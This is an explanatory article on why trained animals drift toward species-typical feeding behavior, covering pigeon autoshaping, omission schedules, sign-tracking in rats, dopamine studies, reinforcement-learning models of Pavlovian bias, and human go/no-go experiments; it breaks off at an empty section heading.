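The best-supported way to increase misbehavior is to take a species that catches or manipulates small objects when it feeds, and reward it with food for handling a small object. Misbehavior may increase further if the object is good to chew. Using water as the reward instead reduces misbehavior, at least in rats. So does choosing a species with little interest in the object, if the task does not depend on that interest. Making the animal more or less hungry has not been shown to help. Even spoiling its appetite may not be enough. Timberlake and Washburne mention an experiment in which an earlier poisoning stopped rats from eating, but the rats still treated the ball bearing as prey.

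The proportion of animals that misbehave is less clear. Boakes and colleagues wrote of "many subjects", and Midgley and colleagues saw misbehavior in both of their experiments. Almost all of the gerbils changed how they worked a lever. The Brelands' figure of 20% of capsule-vending hens is a poor comparison, though it seems lower, because those hens failed at their job while most of the rats and gerbils went on earning food.

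The rat experiments are weak evidence for the Brelands' central claim that behavior an animal has already mastered declines with further practice. Midgley and colleagues observed misbehavior while rats were still learning the task, so it does not need months of practice to develop. Boakes and colleagues mainly found differences between rewards and between kinds of ball, which could exist from the first week of training or appear only in the tenth. In the two least interested grasshopper mice, handling became less frequent with practice, whereas drift would make it more frequent.

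The gerbil results come closest to the misbehavior seen in the pigs. The gerbils learned one way of pressing the lever and later shifted to another that was more typical of their species. Changes in the ratio requirement did not account for the shift, which partly addresses the doubt about the pigs, whose task had been getting harder as their performance fell. But the gerbils' new method still worked the lever, while the pigs' decline was more extreme because it left them short of food. None of these experiments reproduced that decline, and none used pigs or raccoons.

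## Signals that animals treat as food

Boakes and colleagues concluded that their rats were slow to release the balls because the balls had become signals for food. On this view, misbehavior begins when an animal learns that an object regularly comes before food. The object gains value as a signal, and the animal approaches it and handles it as it would handle food. If the task requires a different response, such as letting go of the object, the two responses compete and the animal may lose time or food.

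Pigeons provided a clear test of these steps, because experimenters could use a signal that the bird never had to touch.

### Pecking at a light

Psychologists used to shape pigeons by hand to peck a key, a small disc on the wall that can light up. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, instead lit the key briefly and then gave the bird grain, whether or not it had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026) write in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials. Most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping.

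Birds did not reliably peck if the food came before the light, or if the two came at unrelated times. Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst's *Pavlovian appetitive contingencies and approach versus withdrawal to conditioned stimuli in pigeons* reported the same result with random and backward pairings, and with the light alone. A lit key therefore does not especially attract a pigeon until it predicts food.

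Skinner's idea of superstition is another possible explanation. Grain that arrives just after a peck could reward the peck by accident. This cannot explain the first peck, which happens before food has followed any peck, but food could have accidentally rewarded earlier movements, such as turning toward the key or walking up to it.

Rats do something similar with levers. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which a lit lever slid into the chamber for 15 seconds before each delivery of food. Another lever sometimes slid in from the opposite wall, but no food followed. The rats touched the food lever more, and they licked and gnawed it. Rats that received rewarding brain stimulation instead of food mostly sniffed and pawed the lever.

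Jenkins and Moore found an equally close match between response and reward in 1973. They gave hungry and thirsty pigeons one signal before food and another before water, in random order. Most birds responded to each signal with movements like those they used to eat or drink the reward it predicted. Each bird was both hungry and thirsty throughout, so its general state cannot explain why it treated the two signals differently.

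Chicks can aim feeding movements at a signal for food before they have ever used those movements to feed, so the pigeons' movements need not have come from practice at meals. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed chicks from hatching, so that the birds never approached or pecked at food or water. The chicks still directed feeding movements at a lit key that signaled food and drinking movements at one that signaled water. They did neither when the key signaled sand.

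### When pecking costs food

Under an omission schedule, a given response cancels the coming reward, so the animal cannot be rewarded for that response by accident. Sheffield had developed the method to study salivation. One of his dogs, Vicki, kept salivating at the signal over 800 trials, even though doing so cancelled her food.

Williams and Williams applied the rule to pigeons in 1969, in a procedure later called negative automaintenance. A key lit up for 6 seconds and grain followed, but if the bird pecked the key, the light went off and no grain came. All 10 birds that started under this rule began to peck, and 9 of them persisted. Other birds, which had first learned to peck when pecking brought food, pecked slightly less after the switch but kept going for more than 1,000 trials.

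Losing food redirected the birds' pecking more easily than it stopped it. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes a version of the experiment with a second key that the birds could peck without losing food. Birds that could not keep from pecking were able to shift their pecks to this key.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. Pecking a red key cancelled food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. They matched how often food came on the two kinds of trial, because pecks that cancel food also make the key's light a less reliable signal of food, which might itself reduce pecking. The birds were sensitive to the cancellation rule, but it did not stop them from pecking.

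Pigeons also failed to peck when it would have helped them. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), a peck prevented whatever the key signaled, which was food on some trials and electric shock on others. When the key colors for food and shock were different, the pigeons pecked on the food trials and lost their food, but did not peck on the shock trials and received shocks they could have avoided.

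Even under an omission schedule, food may accidentally reward a bird for approaching the light, because the bird can walk up to it, refrain from pecking and then eat. Hearst and Jenkins addressed this in 1974 by placing the light and the feeder far apart in a long box. Pigeons still went to the light, even though the trip made them lose food. Hearst and Jenkins called this approach to a signal "sign-tracking".

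### Birds that did learn to stop

Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), however, found in *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective* that pigeons almost stopped pecking when pecking cancelled food. They gave 12 pigeons 17 to 27 sessions of this training. Before that, some birds had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary light–food pairings, others had 168 to 237, and others had 4 to 10 sessions in which pecking earned food. Pecking fell in all conditions, to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. A model fitted to the decline predicted that pecking would level off near the rate at which untrained pigeons peck a key.

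The difference from the 1969 results may come partly from the procedure. As Lesaint and colleagues point out, a peck in the earlier experiment turned the light off immediately, while Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed period. In the earlier experiment, on trials without a peck, the last event before food was the light going off. The light's going off may therefore have become a conditioned reinforcer, so that birds pecked partly to cause it. Birds in the later experiment could also peck several times during one light, which makes the pecking rates in the two experiments hard to compare.

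Lesaint and colleagues proposed that the results conflicted because individual pigeons differed. They could imitate both results with a computer model by changing how strongly each simulated pigeon was drawn to the signal, but they adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the two experiments. The simulations therefore show only that individual differences could explain the conflict.

Sanabria and colleagues' result undermines the claim that a pigeon cannot stop pecking at a food signal. It does not challenge the evidence on how such pecking begins, because all 12 birds had learned to peck before the start of the omission schedule, in which every peck cancelled food. Williams and Williams's 10 birds and Woodruff and Starr's chicks began pecking while already on such a schedule. A count of key pecks also leaves out any approaches to the light or pecks at the wall beside it. Lesaint and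 colleagues cite similar evidence of persistence in rats and rabbits.

### Chicks that chased their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, the attractive object was the food cup itself. Hershberger (1986) trained 40 young chicks to eat from a cup, then placed each one in a narrow runway where the cup moved whenever the chick did. For 20 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick started at distance *d* from the cup and walked a distance *x* toward it, the gap grew to *d* − *x* + 2*x* = *d* + *x*. The chick could reach the food only by walking away from it, which made the cup catch up.

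For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick. The gap shrank to *d* − *x*/2, so a chick could reach the food by walking toward it, but this took twice as many steps as with a stationary cup. In each group of 20, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the other half saw everything around them move with it.

Each chick had 10 trials a day for 10 days, with up to a minute per trial. The control chicks reached the food on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and on 94% when the surroundings moved too. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 35% and 22%, respectively. They kept running after the cup, which drove it farther away. When Hershberger switched off the apparatus at the end, all four groups reached the food on 96% to 100% of trials, so the chicks that had failed could walk to a cup and were willing to eat from it.

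Some chicks did manage to walk the other way. A chick moved to a more distant starting point only after four successes in a row, and the average starting point in the cup-only group was well beyond the nearest one. The chicks were only two weeks old at the end of testing and had lived in small, mostly dark cages, so older birds with more experience of walking might have learned faster.

Hershberger ran the experiment to test the theory that animals act to correct the difference between what they see and what they intend to see, not to study Pavlovian conditioning. If their movements suddenly have the reverse effect, each correction makes the error larger. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (2006), Dayan, Niv and colleagues grouped the chicks with pigeons on omission schedules and with the Brelands' animals. They argued that in all these cases, an approach response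 that evolution favored interferes with the action that would bring food. The chicks' behavior fits both explanations. Repeating the experiment with a goal unrelated to food could help distinguish them, since Hershberger's theory predicts the same trouble with anything a chick tries to reach by sight.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Animals of the same species can respond differently to the same signal. In the 1930s Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Some approached the bell and then backed up to eat, while others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan. Approaching the signal is now called sign-tracking, and approaching the place where food will arrive is called goal-tracking. Both responses show that the animal has learned what the signal predicts.

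Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, developed a way to score the difference from the records of 1,878 rats. A lever slid into the chamber for 8 seconds and food followed whatever the rat did. Each day's score is the average of three measures:

- Response bias: (*L* − *C*) / (*L* + *C*), where *L* is how often the rat pressed the lever and *C* is how often it put its head into the food cup
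- Probability difference: the share of trials on which the rat pressed the lever, minus the share on which it entered the cup
- Latency score: how much longer the rat took on average to enter the cup than to press the lever, divided by the signal's 8 seconds

Suppose a rat presses the lever 60 times and enters the cup 20 times, which gives a response bias of 0.5. It presses on 90% of trials and enters the cup on 30%, a difference of 0.6. It takes 2 seconds to reach the lever and 6 to reach the cup, which gives a latency score of 0.5. Its score for the day is the average of these three numbers, about 0.53.

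A rat's final score is its average for the fourth and fifth days of training and can range from −1 to +1. Rats at +0.5 or above count as sign-trackers, those at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers, and the rest as intermediates. Meyer and colleagues called these limits somewhat arbitrary, but the groups were quite distinct in a subset of 370 rats. On average, sign-trackers and goal-trackers made only their preferred response on more than 80% of trials.

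The preference took time to develop. On the first day most rats preferred the food cup, probably because they had already learned to collect food there. By the fourth and fifth days they had clearly split into two groups. Some rats had moved from the cup to the lever as training continued, although food came either way. This small shift toward the signal took days, whereas the shift in the Brelands' pigs took weeks or months.

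The type of signal also affects how an animal responds. In an experiment by Cleland and Davey, which Lewon and Domjan describe, rats approached a light that predicted food, but when a clicking sound predicted food, they went to the food cup. A rat's score therefore depends partly on the apparatus. A trainer who gives an animal a loose object is giving it a signal it can easily approach and handle.

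### What dopamine does at the signal

Flagel and colleagues (2011) compared how the two kinds of rat release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) summarize the results in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*. In trained sign-trackers, dopamine surged when the lever appeared. In goal-trackers, it rose little or not at all then, but it still rose when the food arrived. Blocking dopamine receptors disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

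These results bear on a dispute about what dopamine does. According to one theory, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. As an animal learns that a signal predicts food, the food stops surprising it, so the dopamine response should move from the food to the signal. The response moved this way in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, even though both groups had learned that the lever predicted food.

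Heck and colleagues think this pattern better fits the theory of incentive salience, in which dopamine makes a signal attractive in itself. Other researchers have combined the two theories. In their models, sign-trackers mostly store a value for the signal and update it through prediction errors, while goal-trackers rely more on a representation of what will happen next.

Later work links dopamine to how mice learn to approach a food signal. In *Continuous cholinergic-dopaminergic updating in the nucleus accumbens underlies approaches to reward-predicting cues*, Skirzewski, Princz-Lebel and colleagues (2022) lit one screen for 10 seconds before giving mice strawberry milkshake and lit another screen without giving any. Mice that spent more time near the milkshake screen than near the other one also had larger dopamine responses to it. When the researchers switched which screen came before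 milkshake, the old signal still produced a large dopamine response at first, and the mice kept approaching it for several sessions.

That correlation does not prove that dopamine caused the approach. The experiment also could not repeat Flagel and colleagues' comparison, because few of the mice's visits during the signal were to the place where the milkshake arrived. Acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, was also involved. Mice that released much less of it from certain cells in the region did not tell the screens apart until about the 17th session.

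Heck and colleagues also review evidence that sign-trackers keep approaching the signal after the food becomes less appealing or stops coming, while goal-trackers change their behavior more readily. Recent modeling suggests that this happens because sign-trackers are slow to revise the signal's value, rather than because they give that value too much weight when they choose an action. If this also holds for misbehavior, an animal might persist with a coin because its estimate of the coin's value is out of date, even if the coin attracts it no more strongly than usual.

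Uncertainty can also strengthen sign-tracking. Rats respond more to a lever that signals food only some of the time than to one that always does. A pigeon that pecks on some trials of an omission schedule makes the light a similarly uncertain signal, because food follows only on the trials when it doesn't peck. This might help keep it pecking, although the uncertainty in the rat experiments did not depend on the rats' behavior.

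Researchers now study sign-tracking in people too, usually by recording whether participants look longer at an image that predicts a reward or at the place where the reward will appear. These experiments measure attention, so they provide little evidence about how people handle objects.

### How well the Brelands' cases fit

The baseball chickens resemble pigeons in an autoshaping experiment. The chickens had often seen the ball roll before they were fed, and they chased it even though chasing it had never earned them food. The ball was also an uncertain signal, because food followed only some hits. But the Brelands did not test chickens for which the ball had never predicted food, and those chickens might have chased it too.

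The capsule-vending hens were on something close to an omission schedule, since they lost a meal each time they dragged a capsule into the cage. Individual differences like those among rats could explain why only about 20% of the birds failed, though nobody measured such differences in the hens. The capsules' value as a signal for food does not explain why the hens began grabbing them only when they rolled, since stationary capsules had also come before food.

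The Pavlovian explanation accounts well for the form of the raccoon's and the pigs' misbehavior. These animals treated a coin that predicted food much as their species treat food. The explanation can also account for why they continued even though it lost them food. Unlike a pigeon whose peck cancels the grain, a pig that roots at its coins and finally delivers them still gets to eat. Rooting delayed the food, but the coin still predicted it.

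The pigs' delay is harder to explain. Most pigeons began to peck within 40 pairings, whereas the pigs carried coins efficiently for weeks before they slowed down. The coins must have predicted food almost from the start, so if that was enough to cause rooting, the pigs should have had trouble much earlier. Something else must have made the pigs root more and carry less, perhaps the growing demands of the task.

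The dancing chicken fits this explanation less well. It stood on the platform throughout the wait, and no separate object appeared shortly before the food. Expecting a meal may have brought out the scratching, but that is a less specific claim than saying the bird treated a signal as food.

Some of the minor cases resemble goal-tracking more than sign-tracking. The cats that would not leave the feeder, for example, were staying where the food arrived. Neither account explains the rabbits, which would not go to the feeder even though its regular delivery of food should have attracted them.

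## A mathematical model of the conflict

The Pavlovian explanation leaves open how strongly a food signal must attract an animal to disrupt a trained response, and why the pigs took weeks to slow down. Dayan and colleagues wrote the competition between the Pavlovian and trained responses as a set of equations. Their main example is a pigeon on an omission schedule, where it gets grain only if it doesn't peck the lit key.

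### Learned values and a built-in pull

The model comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. On each trial a simulated pigeon either withholds its peck (N, for "no-go") or pecks (G, for "go"). The reward *r* is 1 if it withholds and 0 if it pecks. The simulated bird keeps three running estimates, which all start at zero:

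- *qN*, the reward to expect from withholding
- *qG*, the reward to expect from pecking
- *v*, the reward to expect when the key lights up, whatever the bird does

After each trial, *v* moves part of the way toward the reward that has just arrived:

new *v* = *v* + η(*r* − *v*)

The learning rate η is a fraction. If η is 0.2, a first reward raises *v* from 0 to 0.2 and a second raises it to 0.36. The other two estimates follow the same rule, but *qN* changes only after the bird withholds a peck and *qG* only after it pecks. *v* is the Pavlovian part of the model because it measures how well the lit key predicts food.

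If the bird chose only by what its actions had earned, its probability of withholding would be

p(withhold) = σ(μ(*qN* − *qG*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, and large positive numbers become values close to 1. The steepness μ sets how strongly the bird favors the better action. After long training *qN* is 1 and *qG* is 0, so with μ = 5 the bird would withhold on 99% of trials.

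To add the Pavlovian pull, Dayan and colleagues introduced a weight ω between 0 and 1. They first measured each action's value relative to *v*, then multiplied the result by 1 − ω. Finally they added ω*v* to pecking alone:

- Withhold: (1 − ω)(*qN* − *v*)
- Peck: (1 − ω)(*qG* − *v*) + ω*v*

The choice depends on the difference between these two lines. When one subtracts the second from the first, the terms in (1 − ω)*v* cancel, which leaves

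p(withhold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(*qN* − *qG*) − ω*v*])

The first term in the square brackets is a learned push toward withholding, and the second is a pull toward the key. The modelers applied the pull to pecking because real pigeons peck at signals for food. In a task that rewarded pecking, the same term would speed up learning, which is how they explain why autoshaping establishes pecking faster than rewarding a pigeon only when it pecks.

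### Where the pigeon settles

After long training, *v* approaches the share of trials that end in food. Food comes only when the bird withholds, so this share equals *p*, the probability of withholding. With *qN* = 1, *qG* = 0 and *v* = *p*, the equation becomes

*p* = σ(μ[1 − ω − ω*p*])

Since *p* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. For μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the right-hand side is σ(1 − 4*p*). A guess of *p* = 0.5 gives 0.27, which is lower than the guess, and *p* = 0.3 gives 0.45, which is higher. The two sides are equal at about *p* = 0.38. When ω = 2/3, *p* = 0.5 makes the bracket zero for any μ, so the bird withholds on half of the trials.

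The table gives the solutions for μ = 5.

| Pavlovian weight ω | Push toward withholding, 1 − ω | Pull toward the key, ω*p* | Share of trials withheld, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The bird keeps pecking even though it has learned that withholding earns food and pecking doesn't. Each time it withholds, the food it earns raises *v*, which makes the next peck more likely. At ω = 0.8, a bird that had just had a long run of meals would have *v* close to 1 and would withhold on only 5% of trials. After a long run of losses, *v* would be close to 0 and the bird would withhold on 73%. These opposite effects keep the withholding rate near 38%.

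Stronger preferences don't help the bird either. If μ increases while ω stays at 0.8, *p* falls toward 0.25, where push and pull are equal.

Dayan and colleagues also simulated an animal walking through an 8-by-12 grid toward food, while a light that had once predicted food shone elsewhere. At intermediate values of ω, the animal's starting position determined whether the light drew it off its path. They compared this with Wolfgang Köhler's observation of dogs that had to run around a fence to reach food. Dogs released far from the food took the detour, but dogs released close to it ran straight at the fence. A pig carrying a coin in its mouth is similarly close to the signal that attracts it.

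### Two keys and two kinds of pigeon

The equations give every peck the same pull, so they cannot explain why pigeons on an omission schedule shift their pecks to a second key that they can peck without losing food. Lesaint and colleagues solved this by attaching a value to each object, such as a key or the feeder.

Their model combines two learning systems. One stores what follows each action and plans ahead, so it learns that pecking the first key loses food. The other does not store these consequences and only updates the value of whichever object the bird has just dealt with. Pecking the first key leads to no food and lowers that key's value, while pecking the harmless key does not prevent food, so the harmless key becomes more attractive. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the simulated birds changed keys, as the real ones had.

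A fixed weight sets how much each system contributes to the choice. With a weight of 0.9 on the object values, the simulated pigeons kept pecking, like the birds in the 1969 experiment, and lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in a session. With a weight of 0.2, they soon stopped, like Sanabria and colleagues' birds. The same weight of 0.9 also reproduced the results of the experiments with extra keys.

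### A raccoon that keeps its token

The pigs and the raccoon had to complete a sequence of actions. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) models how an animal learns such a sequence. In the model, holding a token becomes a conditioned reinforcer, so a raccoon learns to pick one up.

The animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β plays the same role as μ. Modelers usually use the same β for all actions, but Enquist and colleagues let it vary with the stimulus and the behavior, so that evolution could favor certain actions toward certain stimuli. They set β to 3 for keeping a token and to 1 for everything else.

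Suppose depositing the token has a learned value of 2 and keeping it has a learned value of 1. If β = 1 for both actions, the animal keeps the token in 27% of choices between them. If β rises to 3 for keeping and stays at 1 for depositing, it keeps the token 73% of the time, even though keeping still has the lower learned value.

The bias has no effect at first, because it triples a value that starts at zero. It matters only after the token has gained value from its connection with food. In the simulation, the raccoon first learned to pick up and deposit the token, and later mostly held on to it. Enquist and colleagues argue that raccoons could not simply have evolved an inborn high value for keeping objects, because they have to learn which objects are connected with food. A toad, by contrast, needs no training to recognize the small moving objects it attacks.

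### Weeks of mastery before the decline

Dayan and colleagues' equations do not produce the pigs' late decline if ω is fixed. The simulated pigeon starts by withholding on half of the trials and then moves to its plateau. If ω is above 1/2, the first reward already makes withholding less likely. It raises *qN* and *v* by the same amount, η, so the bracket changes by (1 − 2ω)η, which is negative. With ω = 0.8, μ = 5 and η = 0.2, the probability of withholding drops from 50% to 35% after that reward. The bird performs poorly from then on, so it never masters the task before declining.

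The model fits no better if the unwanted response only delays food, as rooting did. Suppose the delay makes a rooted coin worth 0.8, compared with 1 for a coin carried straight to the bank. The learned push toward carrying is only (1 − ω) × 0.2, while *v* settles between 0.8 and 1. Even with ω as low as 0.2 and μ = 5, the pig would carry the coin straight to the bank only about 48% of the time. This helps explain why pigs kept rooting, but makes it harder to explain why they performed the task well for weeks.

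The two-system model has the same problem, because its weight is also fixed. Lesaint and colleagues noted that real pigeons seem to need some time before they start pecking, as if they had to reach a threshold, and that their model does not reproduce this delay.

Only the token model produces the right order, with learning first and decline afterward. In this respect its simulated raccoon is more like the pigs than the Brelands' raccoon, which had trouble as soon as the box appeared. The length of the delay before the decline is still hard to explain. The simulation used a learning rate of 0.25, at which an estimate covers about 94% of the distance to a steady target in ten updates. A lower rate would postpone the decline, but it would also slow the original learning, because the token's value teaches the animal to pick it up. To carry coins efficiently for weeks, the pigs would have had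 to learn quickly that a coin was worth fetching but slowly that it was worth keeping.

For the models to reproduce the pigs' history, something in them would have to change over weeks. The simplest candidate is ω. If it rose gradually from 0.2 to 0.8, the pigeon's success rate would fall from 95% to 38%. Dayan and colleagues suggested a reason for such a change, though they did not simulate it. They proposed that early in training an animal plans by looking ahead to the results of its actions, so it can foresee that a Pavlovian response will lose it food. With practice, they suggested, habit takes over, and because habit relies on stored values without looking ahead, it is more open to interference. They proposed testing this by damaging brain areas that shift the balance between planning and habit.

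However, they also expected any effect of experience on ω to depend on how well Pavlovian responses have worked. Rooting at coins worked badly for the pigs, so their ω should have fallen.

Alternatively, the learned push toward carrying could have weakened. Each prompt delivery may have mattered less as the task grew more demanding, which would reduce the difference between *qN* and *qG* but leave ω unchanged. If pigs that stayed on the easy one-coin task for months also slowed down, the growing demands could not be the cause.

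### The same bias in people

People show a similar conflict when earning a reward requires them not to act. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults did a task with four abstract images. After each image a circle appeared, and the participant either pressed a key to show which side it was on or did nothing. Participants could win £1 with two of the images and lose £1 with the other two. In each pair, the correct response was to press the key for one image and do nothing for the other.

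Participants had 60 trials per image to discover these rules by trial and error, and the correct choice produced the better outcome only 80% of the time. Just 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for learning all four images. Participants were better at learning to press when they could win money than when they could lose it, and better at learning not to press when they could lose money. The extra effort of pressing cannot explain this pattern, because which response was easier to learn depended on whether they could win or lose money.

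The model that best fitted these choices added a Pavlovian term, π*V*, to the value of pressing. Here *V* is the outcome the participant has learned to expect from the image, and π is the strength of the bias. Earning money by not pressing raises *V* and so strengthens the pull to press, as in the pigeon model.

The bias itself has replicated well. Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023), in *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent*, found it in a preregistered online version with 146 adults, and again when 114 of them returned two weeks later. Another preregistered experiment, reported in *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases*, also found more presses for images that signaled a possible win than for those that signaled a possible loss.

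The evidence that success strengthens the bias is weaker. In Saeedpour and colleagues' data, the best model gave the bias a constant size that depended only on whether *V* was positive or negative, so further winnings would not increase the urge to press. The 2012 comparison did not include this model.

Practice also affected people differently from the pigs. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, tested 103 adults on a version with cartoon robots and invited them back 3, 14 and 28 days later. Accuracy rose from 85% in the first session to nearly perfect in later ones, and the bias shrank. Some participants may have noticed that every "press" robot had a "do nothing" partner and worked out the answers by elimination.

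A second experiment with 110 other adults used more robots and removed that shortcut. The bias was larger than in the first experiment, but it still declined somewhat after the first session. These results count against a general rule that Pavlovian interference grows with practice. They are weaker evidence about pigs, because pressing a key for points is not a feeding movement and people can reason about the rules of a game.

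### Choosing the weight afterward

A skeptic can object that ω explains little if researchers choose it after seeing the behavior. With μ = 5, different values of ω can produce any rate of withholding from 24% to 99%. If a bird withholds on 60% of trials, setting ω to about 0.57 reproduces that rate, but this only restates the observation.

The modelers also decide in advance which response gets the advantage. Dayan and colleagues labeled pecking as the Pavlovian action, and Enquist and colleagues assigned the higher β to keeping the token. Neither set of equations implies that a raccoon will rub a coin or that a pig will root at it. A modeler has to learn this by watching the species, as the Brelands said a trainer must.

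The objection would be much weaker if a weight measured on one occasion predicted behavior on another. Results in people are mixed. Saeedpour and colleagues fitted biases for the same participants two weeks apart and found a correlation of only 0.25, well below the usual standard of 0.7. Zorowitz and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.47 for their two bias measures in their first experiment, but about 0.7 or higher for all of the model's measures in their second. Both studies repeated the same task, and a stronger test would use the weight from one task to predict performance on a different one.

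Some predictions do not require a new weight. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, the feeder loses value because it stays in view between trials, when no food comes. They predicted that covering it between trials would make it more attractive while the key was lit, so the birds would make fewer of the key pecks that forfeit food. An experimenter could estimate ω for each pig while it still carried coins well, then check whether the pigs with the highest values slowed down first.

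## Rival explanations compared

To write equations for a pig that roots at its coins, a modeler must already know that pigs root. Psychologists have given five main explanations of why trained animals add unrewarded behavior to a task and why that behavior takes the form it does. Applied to the pigs, they are:

- Accidental reinforcement: food happened to arrive soon after a pig had rooted, so the pig rooted more. The added behavior could be almost anything, and it should differ from one animal to the next.
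- Overpowering instinct: a strong natural way of getting food gradually displaces the trained response, as the Brelands believed. The behavior should look like the species' own food-getting and grow with practice.
- Stimulus substitution: the coin stands in for food, so the pig treats it as it treats food. The behavior should match the animal's response to that particular reward.
- Incentive: the coin becomes attractive because it predicts food. The pig should approach and touch it, but the explanation leaves open what it does next.
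- Behavior system: food brings into play an evolved organization of feeding behavior, and the coin's properties determine which part of it appears. The behavior should depend on both the reward and the signal.

### Pigeons fed at regular intervals

Skinner proposed accidental reinforcement in 1948, after giving hungry pigeons 5 seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird developed a routine, such as turning in circles or swinging its head like a pendulum. In his account, a bird repeats what it was doing when food arrived, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing at the next meal, which strengthens the habit. He noticed that some routines changed form over time, so his theory allows for drift, but it doesn't explain why behavior would drift toward feeding in particular.

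Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept closer records of four pigeons that received free grain 64 times a day, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer sorted the birds' behavior into 16 categories, which let the researchers plot what each bird did in every second between meals. After weeks of training, each bird followed a few rigid sequences. Soon after a meal, it turned, flapped its wings or did something else that varied from bird to bird. All four birds eventually pecked the wall that held the feeder as the next meal approached.

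The way pecking developed counts against accidental reinforcement. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, so this was what they were usually doing when food arrived. Skinner's theory predicts that this habit would grow stronger. Instead, the birds abruptly dropped it and began to peck. One bird started pecking in the eighth session, after about 450 meals, and another in the 28th, after about 1,700. Once a bird started pecking before meals, it never switched to another behavior, even over 45 to 140 sessions.

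Staddon and Simmelhag compared the pigeons' pecking to the behavior of the Brelands' animals, which also began to show feeding behavior before food arrived, although that behavior had not earned them food. Two of the pigeons began to peck only in their eighth and 28th sessions, although their feeding schedule had not changed. An animal can therefore develop new feeding behavior well into training even if its task has not become more demanding, which makes it less likely that the pigs slowed down only because they had to carry more coins. However, unlike the pigs, the pigeons switched to pecking suddenly and lost no food by doing so.

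The pecking also followed the chance of food quite closely. On the irregular schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the last meal. Two birds pecked slightly less during this gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last meal had become a signal for food, and that pigeons peck when food is likely because they peck when they eat.

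But they doubted that substitution was a complete explanation. One bird kept its head in the feeder throughout its 26 sessions on the irregular schedule and began to peck only after the schedule changed. They also cited an experiment in which Rachlin got pigeons to peck a lit key by rewarding them with a reduction in electric shock. Pigeons peck at food, but it is not clear that shock makes them peck.

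### The routine without the pecking

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) reported nine experiments on the same question, most with only four pigeons each. In the usual procedure, a feeder in the wall of a large chamber offered grain every 15 seconds, 40 times a day. The birds soon behaved much alike. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder, then came back to the wall. There they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched it, swung their necks and bobbed their heads until the next meal, but they did not peck the wall.

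If accidental reinforcement had caused this routine, training a different response first should have changed the outcome. Timberlake and Lucas therefore taught two birds to peck the wall for food and two others to turn in circles, then started the free meals. The trained responses soon declined and the usual routine replaced them. In another experiment, four birds that had already developed the routine went 12 sessions without food and came to stand almost motionless. The same routine returned when the meals resumed. Skinner had tried this with one bird, which developed a different habit the second time.

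Pigeons did not consistently spend more time near the feeder when staying there brought food sooner. When staying close cancelled the food, all four new birds still began to step and bob along the feeder wall. One persisted, another soon stood nearly still off to the side, and the other two gradually did more circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. Consequences could therefore reduce the behavior but did not create it. The birds that changed took up movements that Timberlake and Lucas had already seen in other pigeons on this feeding schedule.

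The lack of pecking was a problem for substitution. Timberlake and Lucas got some pecking by training four birds for 50 sessions instead of the usual 20. One bird began to peck frequently around session 20 and another around session 45, and both came to peck in about a fifth of observations. Before they started, they spent days bobbing their heads in a lower, more horizontal posture. This slow progression is closer to the Brelands' idea of drift than the sudden change in Staddon and Simmelhag's birds was.

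Timberlake and Lucas thought that even these pecks were more like searching for food than eating it. Some glanced off the lower part of the wall, and others swept sideways along the floor as if the bird were clearing away litter.

Timberlake and Lucas suggested that earlier researchers had seen more pecking partly because they used other breeds. Breed alone cannot explain the difference from Staddon and Simmelhag's results, because all four of the free-fed birds in that study were White Carneaux, the breed Timberlake and Lucas used in most of their experiments. The shorter time between meals, the smaller chamber or the age of the birds may have contributed. Both sets of results count against accidental reinforcement, but they differ in how closely the behavior resembles eating.

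### A live rat as the signal

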